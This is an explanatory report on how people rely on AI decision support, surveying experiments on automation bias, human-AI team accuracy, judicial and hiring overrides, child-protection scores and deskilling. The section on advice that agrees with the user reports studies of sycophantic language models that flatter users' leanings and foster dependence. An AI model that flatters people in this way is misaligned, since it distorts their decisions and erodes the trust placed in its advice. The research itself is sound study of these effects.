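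Much of this use happens without the employer's involvement. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. So in at least 5% of firms, workers used AI although the firm reported no use in a business function. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes a survey of small-business workers in which 19% said that adoption had come mostly from employees trying tools on their own, compared with 11% who said it had come from the organisation's guidance or direction.

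In an August 2026 Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners, 42% of those who used AI applied it to financial analysis and business planning, up from 18% in 2024, but about 74% had no formal policy on how employees could use it (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) adds that 86% relied on standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All the owners surveyed had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are probably more interested in new tools than the average owner.

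Reliance is very hard to measure when staff use chatbots privately. When a bank's own system scores a loan, the bank can compare the score with the decision and count the overrides. If a manager asks a chatbot which of two employees to lay off and then writes up the choice in his own words, the personnel file contains only the reasons he gave. The conversation may survive in his account, but he can delete it, and an investigator would have to know it existed. Companies can buy versions that keep a log for the employer, but this only helps if staff use them.

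A chatbot's advice is also harder to check than a credit score. A lender can compare last year's scores with the loans that people repaid, but a company that asks whether to close a branch will see only the result of the choice it makes. A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question on different days, so it lacks the consistency that makes a scoring formula attractive. Some managers may depend on a chatbot less than a transcript would suggest, because they can reword the question until they get the answer they already wanted and use it only to justify their decision.

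### When advice turns into action

Companies are also adopting agents, which McKinsey defines as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling up agents in 2026, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Organisations most often scaled up agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, rather than in hiring or lending. Small businesses use agents less. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 18% of owners who used AI had adopted agents, and in the survey of small-business workers, 6% of AI users said they automated workflows with minimal human involvement.

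A single setting can change a system from advising to acting, as with the Patriot air-defence system's automatic mode. Suppose a shop's customer-service software reads complaints and proposes refunds, which an employee approves. If the shop then lets the software pay refunds of up to $50 without asking, whoever set that limit was the last person to make a decision about those refunds.

Decision support is harder to distinguish from decision-making when an agent does a lot of work before it asks for approval. A buyer might tell an agent to find a new packaging supplier. The agent writes to twelve firms, drops nine because of their prices or slow replies, negotiates with the other three and returns with one contract, which the buyer reads carefully and signs. This is still decision support by the definition used so far, because a person formally chose the supplier. But the agent had already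 turned away the other eleven firms, and the buyer may never learn that one of them offered a better price for a slightly larger order.

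## Do people judge for themselves once a system has advised them?

People usually judge for themselves, up to a point. In experiments, they reject much of a system's advice, including some that is right, but they also give up correct answers because the system disagrees. How often they give up correct answers depends on the task, on who is deciding and, to a surprising degree, on how researchers count. In the data behind *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), doctors dropped a correct answer after wrong advice in about 2% of all their decisions, which was 35% of the decisions in which they could have made this mistake.

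### Following too much and too little

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which the approver follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which she misses something the system didn't flag. The nurse whose patient scored 79 could make an error of omission.

Air defence has produced examples of both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame an error in the automated identification and a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew,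 under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The same person can make both errors. A radiologist who feels sure about breast scans but unsure about chest scans might dismiss the software's correct warning about a breast scan and accept its mistaken warning about a chest scan. She should follow the software when it is more likely than she is to be right about the scan in front of her, but she can't observe that directly. She has to go by how sure she feels and how reliable the software seems, and either impression can be wrong. Telling her to distrust software in general might therefore prevent the second error but make the first more likely.

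### Why people follow, and why they refuse

The simplest reason to follow a system's advice is that it saves effort. In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as using a system's output as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a later review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained the bias as a problem of attention. People have limited attention, so they are likely to give less of it to a task that a machine already seems to be handling.

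Many people also treat the system as an authority. About 46% of the 9,000 people Horowitz and Kahn surveyed agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. An approver may assume, sometimes correctly, that the system has data she hasn't seen, or that her employer would not have bought it if it didn't work.

Anchoring is harder to notice in one's own judgement. The first number people see tends to pull their later estimates towards it, even when they don't accept it. Suppose a patient's treatment changes when the share of tumour cells in a sample reaches 25%. A pathologist who would have estimated 20% sees the software's figure of 40% and settles on 30%. She may feel that she has corrected the software, but the patient will get a different treatment because she saw its figure.

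A long run of correct outputs can also discourage people from checking. Suppose a fraud system makes one mistake in every 1,000 cases and a clerk handles 50 cases a day. On average, she would have to check every file for 20 working days to find one error, and all her other checks would seem pointless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The more accurate system can still do less harm overall. If the clerk misses every mistake of a system that errs once in 1,000 cases, one error gets through, compared with 25 if she catches half the mistakes of a system that errs 50 times in 1,000.

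People may refuse a system's advice because a single bad recommendation made them lose faith in it. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers received advice from an AI that was right 85% of the time. They were told beforehand that it might miss images that looked easy to a person, so that one such miss would not put them off. The experiment studied another possible motive for refusal, that workers may not want the people who rehire them to see how much they rely on a machine.

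### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, all from a compulsory international relations course. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, drawn from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of the public in nine countries.

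The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with a limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In each round they gave an answer, saw a recommendation and then kept or changed their answer.

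The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and it was either right or wrong. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. These three variations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no recommendation and could not revise their answer. Each round used a randomly chosen condition.

The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, because in these the participants could check the answer against the guide.

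| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in total | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Regression's estimate of how often people followed wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The chance that someone followed wrong advice was about twice as high as the figures of 3.9% and 9.0%. Those percentages are out of 516 and 1,592 rounds, which match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, right or wrong. In about half of those rounds the advice was right, so nobody could make the mistake. The regression uses only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusts for practice scores, background in AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

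The figure for rejecting correct advice is also a percentage of all rounds, and it is much harder to interpret. If the advice was correct in only half of the rounds, 45% of all rounds is about nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. It is hard to believe that people distrusted the AI that much. The count probably includes everyone who had already given the right answer and kept it. In that case, the near-identical figures are of little use for judging algorithm aversion in either group, and can't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people were more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice.

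Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning closer to what the adviser deserved. In support of this, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser (8.5%) as for one still in testing (4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets were also more sceptical about AI's accuracy, although they were more enthusiastic about its benefits. However, the advice was right or wrong at random, whatever participants were told about testing. The best policy is to ignore advice that is no better than a coin toss, so a group that rarely changes its mind about anything would do well in this experiment but badly with a system that is right 95% of the time.

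The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested adviser, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. The gap between the groups remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

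It isn't clear what caused the difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and experience with AI, though they concede that they cannot prove it. The cadets scored higher on an index of AI background (0.41 against 0.25), but the index had no detectable effect in the regression. West Point may teach something that the index doesn't capture, or it may attract and select people who trust their own judgment.

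Cadets are not serving officers, and few can have approved a real attack. These cadets volunteered and earned a little course credit for finishing, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. The public was surveyed in 2022, three years before the cadets, and chatbots became commonplace in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. This is a good answer for the task, but a weaker one for people's willingness to take an AI's advice. The design also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants without a recommendation had no chance to reconsider. Seven seconds is a tight limit, but nobody was tired or in danger, and nobody would die if they were wrong.

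### What the public does with a little knowledge

In Horowitz and Kahn's full survey, about 1,000 adults in each of the nine countries did the same aircraft task. The researchers mainly wanted to know how people's background in AI affects their reliance on it. Participants with the least background changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

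These percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure willingness to follow advice rather than automation bias. The downward part of the curve is based on relatively few people, since about three quarters of participants scored below roughly 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1.

Confidence also affected how people responded to the AI. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. People also followed the AI's advice more often in harder rounds. The amount of testing the AI had undergone had a clear effect only on participants who already trusted AI more than average. If that holds elsewhere, publishing a system's test results may do little to persuade the staff most suspicious of it.

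### Doctors with right and wrong advice

In some medical experiments, people follow wrong advice far more often than the cadets did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect, but it was still large. The suggestions came from the researchers rather than a working product, and users might soon stop trusting a real system that was wrong this often.

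Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, which Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered in *Trust or Verify?*. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points.

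Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were more resistant. In 560 assessments, they estimated the share of tumour cells in samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of these, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The AI was right in 29 of those cases and wrong in 38, so automation bias occurred in about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't change how often the bias occurred, but when it did occur under time pressure, the estimates were further from the truth.

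A low rate of harm from wrong advice can simply mean that the system is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which only 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%, met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. But the software's prediction was wrong in just 120 readings, and 12 is 10% of those. A hospital can use the 0.2% to estimate how many patients would suffer, but the 10% is a better guide to whether its pathologists would catch the software's mistakes.

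Chanda and colleagues measured how often the same people wrongly rejected advice and how often they wrongly accepted it. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model right, the physician switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Each error therefore occurred in a little over a third of the cases where it was possible.

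### Fluent advice with sources

Unlike a credit score, which is only a number, a language model's advice comes with reasons, written in confident, polished sentences. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* suggests that this makes the advice more credible. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested it directly. To do so, researchers would have to give people the same wrong answer in both fluent and clumsy prose.

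Physicians in *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) were often sceptical of language models because they couldn't see the evidence behind a diagnosis. Citations should help with that, and they did in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues. Physicians whose own answer was wrong accepted the model's correct answer 76.9% of the time if they thought at least one cited source supported it, but only 34% of the time if they thought none did.

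A citation can also seem to support a wrong answer, so looking at the sources, as a careful approver should, does not always protect against error. Physicians who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported the model.

These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the supportive citations at random. Some of the 23 cases may have involved harder questions, on which both the source and the model could easily mislead. Physicians who already found the answer convincing may also have judged its sources more generously, although they were told to judge the two separately.

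### Advice that agrees with the user

A manager who asks a chatbot whether to close a branch often reveals what he is inclined to do, whereas a loan officer checking a credit score has no way to enter the answer she hopes for. Language models tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy, so the manager may become more certain of what he already thought.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including dividing up an investment portfolio and forecasting the stock market. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to have no chat, a chat with an ordinary language model, or a chat with a version instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to bring up an argument if the argument supported the user's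 leaning.

People who talked to the model moved away from their first leaning. The decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did with no chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82% had expected them to move further apart. The more sycophantic version of the model weakened the effect, but it didn't push people further apart than no chat did. The most likely explanation is that even a flattering model mentions things the user hadn't thought of. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary model made people slightly more accurate.

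It also made them more confident, including in tasks where nobody could tell whether their decisions had improved. These tasks were short and self-contained, whereas the manager in the branch example has probably argued for the closure in meetings, which could make him less willing to change his mind.

Some other experiments are less reassuring. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) covers two studies of personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants. People were less willing to make amends after using a model that took their side than after using one that didn't. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this comparison doesn't show how either group would have behaved without AI. They also cite work by Batista and Griffiths as evidence that AI can strengthen confirmation bias when people try to discover a hidden rule.

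Flattery could also affect whom people ask next time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to seek advice from AI as from friends and family. The difference from a neutral chatbot was small, at 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and none of the advice concerned work. If managers react the same way, they may consult fewer colleagues who would disagree with them.

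### Hiring

Automation bias is harder to measure in hiring, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Researchers can instead build a bias into the advice and see whether people adopt it. *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment cited in *Resume-ing Control* (2026), found that biased recommendations from a language model changed people's hiring decisions.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) uses data from a real recruitment platform to compare lists of candidates that recruiters found by searching CVs themselves, lists from automatic matching, and lists that combined the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer to both sexes than the automatic ones, and lists became fairer as recruiters deliberated more. Recruiters can apparently correct some of a system's bias if they put in the work, though a company that bought the software to save their time may not want them to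 spend it this way.

### How far the experiments carry over

In these experiments, people tend to follow advice when they are unsure, when the task is hard and when the adviser seems to have evidence or a good record. They resist when they feel competent and see no support for the advice. These patterns fit common sense and turn up in quite different tasks, so they probably hold at work too, although the exact percentages are much less likely to.

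The cadets and the dermatologists both committed to an answer before they saw the advice. An approver usually sees the recommendation first and has no answer of her own to defend, so anchoring could affect her more strongly. The researchers also gave far more wrong advice than a working system normally would. It was wrong about half the time at West Point and in three of six cases for the doctors in Pakistan. An approver whose system errs once in 1,000 cases has much more reason to stop checking.

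Other differences tend to make people rely less on a system in practice than in a study. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order a test, and she has to live with the result. According to Horowitz and Kahn, research on algorithm aversion also suggests that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks, which leave out much of what a doctor faces in a real consultation.

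One trial in real clinics found evidence that physicians didn't adopt a chatbot's text wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't, and a classifier could barely distinguish them. The two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. But the comparison didn't isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong, so it can't show what the physicians would have done with a bad assessment.

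Override rates from real workplaces, such as those of the Polish job-centre clerks, don't show how often people follow wrong advice. To measure that, someone has to know which advice was wrong. Airports solve this problem by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and counting how many their screeners find. A bank could do the same with a few invented loan files. An armed force could plant false targets in an exercise but hardly in combat, so how often people follow wrong advice is hardest to measure in war, where it matters most for civilians.

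## Do people and systems decide better together than either alone?

On average, people decide better with a system's advice than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. A person who approves or rejects the advice can lower accuracy even when she catches wrong advice, because she also rejects some that was right.

### How an approver adds or loses accuracy

Suppose a system is right with probability *a*. When its advice is right, the approver keeps it with probability *k*. When its advice is wrong, she rescues the decision by choosing the right answer with probability *r*. Their joint accuracy is:

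*ak* + (1 − *a*)*r*

The system alone would be right with probability *a*. If the approver corrects a share *r* of its errors and keeps a share *k* of its right answers, she improves accuracy only if the errors she corrects, (1 − *a*)*r*, outnumber the right answers she changes to wrong ones, *a*(1 − *k*).

In 1,000 cases, a system with *a* = 0.90 makes 100 errors, and an approver with *r* = 0.40 corrects 40 of them. If her *k* is 0.95, she also wrongly overrules 45 of the 900 correct recommendations, so the pair gets 89.5% right, slightly worse than the system alone. If her *k* is 0.97, she wrongly overrules only 27, and the pair gets 91.3% right. An approver could hardly tell from her own work which *k* she has, because the two cases differ by only 18 decisions in 1,000.

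A better system leaves her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. The table keeps *r* at 0.40.

| System's accuracy | Errors she corrects in 1,000 cases | Share of right advice she can reject before she lowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 160 | 26.7% |
| 75% | 100 | 13.3% |
| 90% | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 4 | 0.4% |

When the system is right 99% of the time, she probably corrects less than the 40% of its errors still assumed here. People check less when errors are rare, and the few that remain may be in cases that people also find hard. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes one term for how much the errors of person and machine overlap and another for how well a person's confidence tracks whether she is right. On the other hand, *k* may rise as people come to trust a good system.

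In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the very experienced radiologists had a measured *k* of 0.823 and *r* of 0.455. By the formula, if those rates stayed the same with other software, these radiologists would improve the accuracy only of a system that was right less than 72% of the time. For the inexperienced radiologists, the limit is just under 50%.

But accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose a targeting system proposes 1,000 objects as military targets and 100 of them are civilian. The approver with *k* = 0.95 removes 40 civilian objects and 45 military ones from the list. Accuracy falls by half a percentage point, but 40 civilian objects escape attack, and the force may be able to attack the 45 military ones later. Similarly, if a bank loses $10,000 on a default and earns $1,000 on a repaid loan, a loan officer who overrules the software's approvals saves the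 bank money as long as she stops more than one default for every ten good borrowers she turns away.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give false alarms a weight relative to missed cases, since the two errors may not be equally bad. With a weight of one, their measure is the ordinary error rate. The same data can favour the person at one weight and the system at another, so somebody has to decide how bad each error is before judging which decides better.

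### What the experiments add up to

The usual starting point is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments come from 74 papers, selected from 5,126, that reported how well people and AI did alone and together. To compare very different tasks, the meta-analysis expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

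| People with AI, compared with | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when choosing from set options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when creating something, such as a text | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The better of the two, where people beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 |

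The results apply directly to decision support because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. But the results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any single product.

One group of researchers ran two tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When classifying images of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors about birds, even if they never rejected a right answer. With the hotel reviews, they rejected more of the AI's right answers than they corrected wrong ones, so they were less accurate with the AI than the AI was alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who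 are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine.

When a system outperforms the staff, the two together tend to do worse than the system alone, which is awkward for an organisation that bought the system because it was better. Maven may have been the opposite case, since Pentagon figures from 2024 showed that human analysts identified objects more accurately than it did. Analysts who check its detections might therefore do better than either the analysts or the system alone. A commander who approves the target without opening the image doesn't bring the analysts' skill to the decision.

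Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern, with some complications. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update to their 2024 meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis*. The update covers only generative AI, and AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and extracting. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35).

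The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. It is somewhat worse than the 2024 figure, as the formula would predict if the AI had improved, but the margins of error overlap. Leaving out the most unusual experiments shrinks the second figure to −0.20. The team checked 30 papers at each stage by hand, and a second AI model found no wrong averages or sample sizes in another 30. Independent researchers have not yet repeated the checks. The update also excludes simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about credit or bail scores.

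In the update, people gained more when they and the AI handled different parts of a task. Their gain over working alone was also larger when the AI provided explanations, which had made no measurable difference in 2024. Both findings are exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In a business experiment reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who saw a language model's advice when deciding how much stock to order scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, people without the model or the model alone. All three arrangements also had a conventional ordering formula to start from, so even the "human-only" group had some decision support. The experiment used three demand scenarios, and a shop with less predictable customers might get a different result.

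### Overrides in hiring and in court

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to know whether an override was right. If a judge detains someone whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime. Employers have the same problem with applicants they reject.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, got round this by comparing managers. They studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work but let managers hire against its recommendations. An earlier version of the paper covers 131 locations that adopted the test at different times, and reports that workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who overruled the test most made worse hires. They should have made better ones if they knew something useful about the applicants.

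Length of stay is a narrow measure, and a manager might prefer an excellent worker who leaves after six months. The comparison is also between managers rather than individual decisions, so some of the overrides may well have been good.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and that most of these judges chose no better than at random. If a system gives yes-or-no advice and is right more than half the time, overriding it at random lowers accuracy. The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. A court that ended all judges' discretion would therefore lose some good decisions, but to keep only the good ones, it would first have to identify the judges who make them.

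Public pressure doesn't seem to help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow algorithmic advice to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to their usual habits soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases in which a judge saw or didn't see an algorithm's recommendation on whether to demand cash bail. Random assignment should have made the two groups of defendants alike, so the researchers could compare the judge's errors with and without the advice. The judge agreed with the algorithm slightly more often after seeing its recommendation, but made about as many errors as before. The algorithm alone would have done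 worse than the judge, mainly by demanding bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble.

The algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%, with or without the advice. Only 5% of cases ended in a new violent offence. Some of the algorithm's false alarms may therefore come from the threshold the county chose, and a higher one might have narrowed the gap between the algorithm and the judge. These are interim results from a single judge, who could be as unusual as the best tenth of judges in the other city.

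Some overrides that look like mistakes may serve a different aim. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied judges who saw risk scores when sentencing. The judges departed systematically from the recommendations, which suggests that they cared about more than the risk of reoffending. A judge might, for example, give a 19-year-old a short sentence because he is young, even though youth raises his score. Risk assessment brought no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. Stevenson and Doleac also reported, in an earlier version of the paper, that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

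In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this literature and conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. This could be because judges ignore good advice or because the advice adds little to what they already know. Evidence from the cities above provides some support for each explanation.

### Doctors with language models

There is little evidence from medicine, despite the number of products available. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified. Only two could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy. Their average favoured doctors with a language model by a factor of 1.59, but the margin of error ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the model could have made diagnosis much worse or much better.

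Doctors with a model scored about five percentage points higher on combined measures of diagnosis and treatment, also from two studies. The review could not rule out a large loss in a new setting. The quality of documentation improved, although 26% to 36% of it still contained factual errors. Doctors saved no time overall. In studies that also tested the model alone, adding a doctor didn't always improve the results.

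Trials that record a doctor's answer before and after the advice are more informative, because they show how often doctors changed a wrong answer to a right one and how often they did the reverse. In the trials described earlier, the dermatology physicians corrected more answers than they made worse, but the pathologists who crossed the treatment threshold after seeing the software's estimate were wrong to do so slightly more often than they were right.

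### What people know that the system doesn't

The best evidence for keeping a person involved comes from child protection. Hotline workers in Allegheny County see a risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault sometimes made the tool show the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did.

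When the score shown was between 11 and 15, the workers sent investigators to almost 60% of the families whose true score was higher, but to only about 30% of the rest. The workers seem to have been right, since more than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

The workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. At the top of the scale, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The workers sent investigators to 66% of all families the tool flagged this way and to 57% of those it should not have flagged. Some of the wrongly flagged families may have needed a visit for other reasons.

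The fault was also unusually easy to notice. It often set entries in a family's history to zero, while the workers could still see the correct history in the county's records. Checking the records won't reveal a model's error if it is wrong because nobody recorded the relevant fact.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar score in a randomised trial with 4,681 children in another American county. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. They could consult the score, which predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, for a random set of families. The researchers used hospital records to see what happened to the children, so they did not have to rely on the agency's own judgement of its decisions.

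Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated about as many families as before, and no more of those with high scores. They seem to have chosen better which families to investigate, since the children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than in the control group. Almost all the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

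The notes suggest how this worked. When teams had the score, they wrote more often about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from piecing together the family's history and left more time for the new allegation. The teams may also have considered whether a visit would help, which is different from how much danger a child is in. A child with a score of 19 whose father has just moved out might gain less from a visit than a child with a score of 12 whose mother has a violent new partner.

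The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, for legal and practical reasons. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score would have done better than the algorithm alone, but this estimate depends on modelling. The statistical evidence that these teams chose more accurately which families to leave alone is also only borderline. Even so, a fall in injuries is a more useful result than most in this field, where researchers often have to treat agreement with a later decision as success.

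### When overriding helps

An override is most likely to help when the approver knows something the system didn't use. A hotline worker has heard the caller, and a loan officer may know that a borrower missed payments during a hospital stay. A commander may have heard that a clinic moved into a building last week, while the software has only older images. Approvers also need time to connect what they know to the case in front of them. They help much less when they give a different weight to facts already in the score, which is probably what many of the unsuccessful managers and judges were doing.

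Overriding only for a specific reason also makes overrides rarer, which can raise joint accuracy even if the approver catches fewer errors. Suppose the approver from the first example stops overruling advice that merely feels wrong. She now corrects 30% of the system's errors instead of 40%, but accepts 99% of its correct advice instead of 95%. If the system is right 90% of the time, joint accuracy rises from 89.5% to 92.1%. This approach wouldn't suit a task where the errors she now misses are the serious ones.

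The person using the system must also be good enough at the task to recognise when the system is wrong. The Allegheny workers had learned to assess families before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this helped the workers notice the faulty scores, but leave open whether those who started after the tool arrived would have done as well.

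## Does long use weaken the ability to decide without the system?

Long use can weaken this ability, but nobody yet knows by how much among working professionals. In the best-known study, experienced Polish doctors found fewer growths without AI within months of starting to use it. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no clear loss of ability after doctors stopped using AI. Short experiments on learners give firmer evidence that people do worse alone after relying on a machine for answers.

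### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can weaken the skills of operators in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a plant because they think the machine is more reliable than the operator, but they keep the operator to take over when something goes wrong. The operator then spends most shifts watching. Manual skill deteriorates without use, and so does the ability to recall how the plant behaves. When the operator finally has to step in, the plant is probably doing something unusual, so the operator needs more skill than normal but has less than before. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because they give people the least practice.

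Skill alone isn't enough to take over suddenly from an automated system. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching an automated plant may lack that feel.

An approver makes a decision on every case, but Bainbridge thought that following a computer's advice gives a person no practice in working out the answer. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds that if the advice is usually right, following it is sensible each time, but doing so repeatedly removes the practice through which expertise forms.

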